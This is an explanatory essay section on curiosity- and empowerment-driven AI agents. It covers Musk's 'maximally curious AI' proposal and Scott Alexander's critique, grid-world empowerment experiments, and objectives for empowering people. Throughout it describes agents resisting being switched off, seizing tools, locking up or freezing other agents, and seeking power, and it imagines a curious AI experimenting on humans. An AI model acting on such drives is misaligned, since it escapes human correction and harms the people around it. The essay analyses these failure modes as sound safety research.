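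KL-KSA, the knowledge-seeker for random worlds, provably avoids traps, and Leike and Hutter report that knowledge-seekers are strongly asymptotically optimal in deterministic computable worlds. These results seem to conflict with the theorem, but the theorem doesn't force a knowledge-seeker in such a world to keep opening the door. The agent values information instead of reward, so the imagined world in the theorem's proof would have to keep teaching it at the maximum rate forever. No deterministic computable world can do this, because an agent with the universal prior can learn at most about $K$ bits in total from a world described by a program of $K$ bits.

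KL-KSA may still open the door once, because the trap proof covers known traps and this door is only a possible one. If it could wait, it would learn everything else first, as with the unmarked door to the locked cupboard. Suppose it has to decide now, and the door has a 1 per cent chance of locking it in for good. It expects to learn 0.081 bits by finding out, so it opens the door if it could learn less than about 8 bits elsewhere.

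Cohen and colleagues' solution is an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human expert. The more Mentee expects to learn from exploring, the more likely it is to hand over control. Cohen and colleagues prove that its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and that it asks for help less and less often. Mentee is only as safe as its mentor, and it depends on a teacher, whereas Orseau wanted his knowledge-seeker to be independent of teachers.

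### Would a curious AI protect people?

In July 2023, Elon Musk, who had just founded the AI company xAI, suggested that curiosity could make AI safe for people. He argued that a maximally curious AI that tried to understand the universe would be "pro-humanity", because "humanity is just much more interesting than not". He said Earth is vastly more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming morality into an AI, which raises the question of whose morality to use. He also worried that an AI taught one set of values might flip to the opposite set.

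Scott Alexander (2023), in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, sympathised with the aim but thought the plan would be bad for people if it worked. He pointed out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that their curiosity usually harms the flies. A curious AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or make half of humanity suffer so that it could compare the two halves.

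The formula for information gain supports his worry about experiments. Suppose people who eat breakfast live longer, and an agent thinks it equally likely that breakfast keeps them healthy or that healthy people are more inclined to eat it. If both explanations fit everything people do when left alone, watching them yields 0 bits. Forcing randomly chosen people to skip breakfast for decades could yield up to 1 bit. The formula doesn't subtract anything for harming those people or for acting without their consent.

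Musk could reply that a far-sighted knowledge-seeker avoids destroying anything it hasn't finished studying, for the same reason that it avoids traps. This is probably his best argument, and it would apply equally to an unexplored rainforest. But it gives the AI a reason to spare people only while it can still learn from them. Alexander notes that scientists have raised colonies of happy rats, learned what happened, and gone back to less pleasant experiments. The AI might also dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles and then study simulated people, which could take fewer resources than keeping human society intact.

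The AI would compare human society with the most informative use of the same matter and energy, so the comparison with Mars doesn't settle the question. If it would learn 100 bits from people over its time horizon, and 150 from a particle accelerator made from their planet, it would build the accelerator. Alexander predicts that the AI would do something like this after scanning everyone and running its simulations.

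He also suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity have a "superstimulus", something boring to us that scores higher than anything we care about. Noise is the superstimulus for surprise, and Yudkowsky's device is the one for compression progress. An ideal agent that seeks information gain doesn't have this obvious weakness, but people are still only one of the things it could study.

Alexander's other main objection is that nobody knows how to give an AI this goal reliably. Suppose engineers reward it whenever it seems curious, and it uncovers Mayan cities in Guatemala and sends probes to Neptune's moons. It may have learned to want complete knowledge of every atom in the solar system, which would be easiest to achieve if the solar system were empty. Or it may be curious only about things that already exist, and forbid people to have children because the children would complicate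 matters. Training directly on a formula would make the intended goal clearer, but the AI could still learn a different goal that also earned high scores in training.

Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders. Its owner could tell it to be curious and then tell it to stop, whereas an AI whose only goal is curiosity has no reason to obey. Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeker, which guards its own code, would have a reason to resist. Alexander adds that Musk would still be choosing the AI's goal, but couldn't reverse the choice later. Alexander sees little evidence for the fear that values might flip, and says that curiosity could flip too, producing an AI that preferred moon dust to cities.

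Musk has kept to his view that a "maximally curious AI is the safest AI". The News International's *Why Elon Musk believes guardrails or kill switches won't save humanity* quotes him saying this in a video then circulating online. He says the same of a "maximally truth-seeking" AI, though the two aren't equivalent, since an AI could tell the truth about everything it knew without wanting to learn more. In the quoted remarks, he doesn't say how to measure curiosity.

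The critic Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (2026) that xAI's former safety team has left and that Musk responded by saying safety is everyone's job there. By his account, Musk also no longer seems very concerned about whether humans survive, as long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent. That would be a weaker aim than the one Musk defended in 2023, when he wanted AI to be curious so that it would keep people alive.

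## What an agent driven by empowerment would do

A curious agent eventually runs out of things to learn in a place, while an agent driven by empowerment can stay in the hall forever. We can work out much of its other behaviour from the definition of empowerment.

### Drives that follow from the definition

Salge and colleagues point out that the agent avoids dying even without a penalty for it, because death counts as zero empowerment. It also has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, whatever their purpose.

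But the agent values staying alive only because it can't have influence otherwise. It would have zero empowerment whether it was dead or locked in a cupboard, so it would be indifferent between dying and living in the cupboard for good. It would also risk its life to gain empowerment. Suppose a dangerous passage leads from the hall, where its empowerment is 2 bits, to a room with 16 lamps, where it would be 4 bits. An agent that maximises its expected empowerment will take the passage if its chance of surviving is better than 50 per cent.

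The logarithm makes the agent more careful as it gains options, because doubling the number of outcomes always adds 1 bit. An agent with 4 outcomes would accept up to a one-in-three chance of death to double them, while an agent with 1,024 would accept only up to one in eleven.

The agent avoids confinement for the same reason. A knowledge-seeking agent would eventually open the unmarked door, despite the 50 per cent chance of being locked in a cupboard. An empowerment-driven agent in the hall would leave it shut, because opening it would cut its expected empowerment from 2 bits to 1. Salge and colleagues think this aversion to getting stuck could be useful in robots. It would be less useful if someone needed to keep the robot confined.

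An agent driven by empowerment would value tools because they increase the number of outcomes it can bring about. Suppose the agent has eight sealed bottles and can sense which ones are open. Without a corkscrew, it has 0 bits of empowerment over them. With one, it can open any one of the eight at the next step or leave them all shut. That gives it nine possible outcomes, or 3.17 bits of empowerment. The agent therefore has a reason to fetch a corkscrew or take someone else's.

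The agent has reason to keep the corkscrew but not to use it. Nobody can put a cork back, so after opening one bottle the agent has eight possible outcomes left (3 bits), and after opening the last it has no choice. If the corkscrew would break on its first use, opening one bottle would reduce the agent's empowerment from 3.17 bits to 0.

The agent would make an exception if one of the bottles contained the key to a bigger room, because it gives up an option only when doing so gains it more options.

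### Agents that rebuild their surroundings

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, tested how an agent driven by empowerment behaves when it can change the terrain. Its world resembles Minecraft and consists of earth blocks and empty spaces. The agent can walk and can pick up, put down or destroy blocks, but it can carry only one at a time.

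The agent has twelve actions, so there are about 15 quadrillion sequences of 15 steps. For each action it might take next, the program tries 1,000 random sequences from the resulting position and takes the logarithm of the number of different places where the agent ends up. The agent chooses the action with the highest estimated empowerment. It has an exact model of the world, and only its own location counts as an outcome.

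In the first experiment, the researchers gave the same program three different bodies and let each one act for 1,000 turns in a small world half full of earth.

| Body | What it can do | What it usually did |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing | Step up onto a block | Dug down, then used the blocks to build staircases |
| Non-climbing | Walk on level ground only | Stayed where it was |
| Flying | Move up and down freely | Dug out the middle of the world and destroyed the blocks |

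The agent that couldn't climb stayed on the surface, because it could never get out of a hole it dug. But its empowerment estimate included all the places it could have reached by digging, so it got credit for options it was never going to use. Salge and colleagues mention an alternative called sustainable empowerment, which counts only places from which the agent could return.

In the second experiment, a stream of lava divided the world, and the agent started on the smaller side. Touching the lava killed the agent. Nearly every agent immediately picked up a block, placed it over the stream and crossed to the larger side. The agents did this without planning the whole bridge, because each step was worth taking by itself. Carrying a block gave an agent more options, and placing it over the lava gave it even more.

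In the third, lava spread from one corner across the whole surface. At first it cut off so few places that the agents largely ignored it. Later, most put down a block and stood on it as an island, some dug a cave and sealed the roof, and others stopped the flow with a dam and a trench. These differences came only from random sampling. No agent died in about 50 trials, but some of those on islands had only one block to stand on and did nothing from then on.

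An engineer could also keep an agent out of lava by penalising contact with it. Salge and colleagues reply that such an agent would only avoid the lava, and wouldn't dig tunnels or build bridges unless someone added a reward for each. The behaviour of the agent driven by empowerment is good evidence that one formula can produce varied and sensible actions. But the worlds were very small (the largest had 168 cells), and the agent could always predict the results of its actions exactly. The sampling also makes it neglect places that are hard to reach. If one random sequence in 1,000 leads to a place, the program will miss it about 37 per cent of the time.

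### When there are other agents

These building projects could help or harm a second agent, depending on its body. Salge and colleagues note that another climbing agent could use the first one's staircase and would immediately gain empowerment. But when they put an agent with a different body into a world that another had rebuilt, it usually had less empowerment than the builder. The flying agent, for example, destroyed the blocks that a climbing agent would have used for stairs.

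Agents can also interfere with each other directly. Suppose two agents share the hall, and when both press a button, the lamps respond to only one press, chosen at random. The first agent's empowerment then depends on what the second one does.

| Second agent | First agent's empowerment |
|---|---|
| Never presses a button | 2 bits |
| Always presses the third button | 0.81 bits |
| Presses buttons at random | 0.45 bits |

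The second agent reduces the first agent's empowerment more when it is unpredictable, because its presses then act as noise on the first agent's channel. Salge and colleagues report the same pattern in earlier research, where agents could raise their overall empowerment by coordinating, while uncoordinated, unpredictable agents lowered the empowerment of an agent that had to deal with them. In one set of simulations, agents that could sense how many others were nearby formed clusters, because they could vary what they sensed only if others were around.

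An empowerment-driven agent could get its 2 bits back by locking the second agent in the cupboard, which would leave the second agent with 0 bits. It could do better if the second agent obeyed it. If the second agent went to the lever room and set the lamp there on command, and the first could see that lamp, the first would control eight combinations of lamps, or 3 bits. So the agent has a reason to keep others alive if they are useful, but the formula gives no weight to what they want.

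### Do universal learners seek empowerment?

The usual explanation of power-seeking in AI is that power is a means to reward, as in Turner's work on optimal policies. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that an ideal learning agent would also seek power when no final reward calls for it. Their argument concerns Self-AIXI, a relative of AIXI that learns from experience and predicts its own actions instead of searching through every possible plan. It runs as follows:

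1. Self-AIXI predicts its next action with a weighted mixture of policies, $\zeta$. Earlier work proved that, under suitable assumptions, its performance approaches AIXI's.
2. Hayashi and Takahashi add a penalty for the divergence between $\zeta$ and the optimal policy, $\pi^*$.
3. They define a variational empowerment, which is ordinary empowerment minus that divergence, added up over the steps of the plan and averaged over possible histories:

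$$\mathcal{E}_\phi = \mathfrak{E} - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*_i \,\|\, \zeta_i)\right]$$

4. As the agent learns, the divergence falls to zero, so variational empowerment reaches its maximum. They conclude that AIXI, too, is an agent that maximises empowerment.

The conclusion depends on the fourth step, which confuses the maximum of $\mathcal{E}_\phi$ in the agent's current situation with its maximum across all situations. When the divergence reaches zero, $\mathcal{E}_\phi$ equals the ordinary empowerment of whatever situation the agent is in, but the agent need not have moved anywhere with more control. Suppose an engineer gives AIXI one point for each time step it spends in the cupboard. AIXI will learn to stay there, and its variational empowerment will reach the maximum possible in the cupboard, which is 0 bits. An agent that sought empowerment would have gone to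 the hall, where it would have more control.

Hayashi and Takahashi's derivation of the formula also has a problem. It takes the probabilities of the agent's actions from the optimal policy, which seldom has the frequencies that empowerment requires. An agent rewarded for the third lamp presses the third button every time, so its actions carry 0 bits even though its empowerment is 2 bits.

The added penalty may not affect what the agent does. Hayashi and Takahashi acknowledge in an appendix that the penalty can be the same for every action, for example when the optimal policy is deterministic. The agent then chooses as the original Self-AIXI would.

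The paper reports no experiments and describes its results as primarily conceptual. It illustrates its conclusion with an agent choosing between two regions that yield the same short-term reward. An empowerment-seeking agent prefers the region where it has more control, but this example assumes the drive that the argument was supposed to derive.

Hayashi and Takahashi warn that even an AI scientist motivated purely by curiosity might seek power. This is plausible because such an agent would need instruments, energy and time to run its experiments, and would therefore want power as a means to learning.

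### Empowering people instead

A drive that makes an agent take tools such as corkscrews and lock up its neighbours to increase its own options might be more welcome if it increased someone else's instead. In 2017 Salge and Polani proposed using empowerment in place of Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, the fictional rules that make robots protect people, obey them and preserve themselves.

Other researchers have used the idea to build assistants that increase their user's empowerment. Assistants usually try to infer what the user wants and help bring it about, which can go badly if they infer the wrong goal. An assistant that increases empowerment doesn't have to guess the goal. If a person is locked in the cupboard, it can unlock the door without knowing which lamp, if any, the person wants to light.

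The assistant still needs a way to estimate the user's empowerment. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) describes a shortcut by Du and colleagues, who simulate the user moving at random and measure the variance in where the user ends up. Myers and colleagues use learned representations instead.

Using the variance of reachable positions as a shortcut can reverse the ranking of two situations. Suppose a person can reach two spots 10 metres apart in one situation, and ten spots in a row, 1 metre apart, in the other. The variance is 25 in the first and 8.25 in the second, so an assistant using this shortcut would prefer to give the person two options rather than ten.

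Even with a perfect estimate of a person's empowerment, the assistant would value her ability to choose but not her getting what she chooses. If the eight bottles belong to her and she wants a drink, every bottle she opens lowers her empowerment. The assistant shouldn't hide the corkscrew, because that would leave her with 0 bits, but it would have a reason to talk her out of using it. For similar reasons, it might discourage her from giving away her savings or moving to a remote island.

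### The bystander in the hallway

Yang and colleagues tested how an assistant that empowers only one person affects others. They built small grid worlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each earned a reward for reaching a goal square, and in some grids they had to fetch a key first. Both could stand on the goal at once, so both could succeed.

They trained assistants on four objectives: an estimate of the user's empowerment, Du's variance measure, the number of places the user could reach, and the entropy of those places. They then looked closely at four grids:

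- In the first, the assistant could push and pull boxes. It freed the user by pushing a box into a hallway, which trapped the bystander, and it never pulled the box back. The user would have been just as well off if the assistant had simply stepped aside.
- In the second, it could only push. It helped the user less but harmed the bystander about as much.
- In the third, it had no body and could move any box on the grid. The bystander still lost empowerment.
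- In the fourth, it could also freeze the bystander for four steps, and it learned to do this more and more often during training.

Every objective reduced the bystander's empowerment in all of these grids. We would expect the freezing in the shared hall, because people in these worlds can't walk through each other and a moving bystander can get in the user's way.

Yang and colleagues then made 110 versions of the first grid by moving the key and the goal. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, which kept the assistant from blocking the way with the box. The walls, boxes and starting positions never changed, and the assistant couldn't see anyone's goal, so the versions mostly repeat the same problem and are weaker evidence than 110 distinct grids would be.

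Yang and colleagues also say that they designed the layouts by hand and that the harm requires a bottleneck. The experiments therefore show that the harm can happen easily, but not how common it would be in a home or a hospital.

An obvious remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of the two people's empowerment. This raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of the 106 versions and had no significant effect on it in the rest, but the user earned significantly less reward than before. Someone therefore has to decide how to weigh helping the user against the bystander's freedom, which the formula for empowerment doesn't specify.

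### Whose options, which ones and for how long

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham have tried to make these decisions explicit. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, designed an objective for an AI system that works among many people. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive most of a revised version from axioms. The system doesn't try to learn what anyone actually wants. It considers a wide range of goals that each person might have, and estimates the probability $C_g$ that the person would reach goal $g$, counting later success for less. A person's power is then

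$$I_h = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,2}$$

Under Heitzig and Potham's measure, a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power. A person who can choose only between two coin tosses, with four different possible results, can reach any given result only half the time and has 0 bits. Klyubin's measure gives both people 1 bit. The results differ because Heitzig and Potham's measure squares the probability of reaching each result, which they include to make the system prefer reliable options. Their axioms require an exponent above 1, and they argue that 2 is a natural choice.

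To combine people, they use

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

where $\xi$ controls how strongly the system avoids inequality. In the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham suggest setting it to 1. The table compares the result with a simple sum, like the one that Yang and colleagues tested.

| First person | Second person | Sum | $P$ with $\xi = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 2 bits | 4 | 1.00 |
| 4 bits | 0 bits | 4 | −0.09 |
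| 4 bits | 1 bit | 5 | 0.83 |
| 20 bits | 1 bit | 21 | Just under 1 |

The first two cases have the same sum, and the last has a much higher one. With $P$, no gain for the first person can make up for taking 1 bit from the second. This should stop an assistant from trapping a bystander for a small benefit to its user. But the designer sets this limit, and with $\xi = 2$, no gain could make up for a loss of half a bit.

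The formula also takes the list of people as given. Every additional person with limited power lowers $P$. If a third person with 2 bits joins two others with 2 bits each, $P$ falls from 1 to 0.42, although nobody has lost anything. A system that could influence the number of people would then have a reason to prefer fewer, unless the designer fixed the list in advance or compared populations in some other way.

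The designer must also decide which goals to count. One axiom requires the system to treat all goals alike, and another requires only that every state belong to at least one goal. Suppose the system can give a person either the hall or a telephone. If the list of goals distinguishes four lamps but only "makes a call" and "doesn't make a call", the hall is worth 2 bits and the telephone 1. If the list replaces "makes a call" with a separate goal for each of eight people she could call, the telephone is worth 3.17 bits. Heitzig and Potham hope to extract the list from language models, which have learned about human goals, so that engineers don't have to write it by hand. The system would then inherit whatever distinctions the model happened to make.

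The time horizon can also change the system's advice. Suppose someone has 2 bits of power each year. A one-year course would reduce this to 1 bit while it lasted and raise it to 3 bits afterwards. A system that adds up the bits will favour the course only if its horizon is longer than two years. Heitzig and Potham's objective gives bad years extra weight, and another parameter, $\eta$, controls how much. With $\eta = 2$ and no discounting, the system would favour the course only if its horizon were longer than five years.

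Heitzig and Potham expect a system with their objective to follow orders, accept correction and avoid irreversible changes. They also expect it to protect itself from harm, since it can't empower anyone once it is out of action. An aversion to being switched off could therefore return as a means of helping people, and whether the system would still accept correction depends on how it weighs that against protecting itself. In the 2026 paper they leave empirical tests to a companion paper, and in the earlier one they say only that such an objective "might" be beneficial and safer than maximising utility directly. As a precaution, their system favours higher-scoring actions without always choosing the highest-scoring one, and the designer sets how strongly it favours them.
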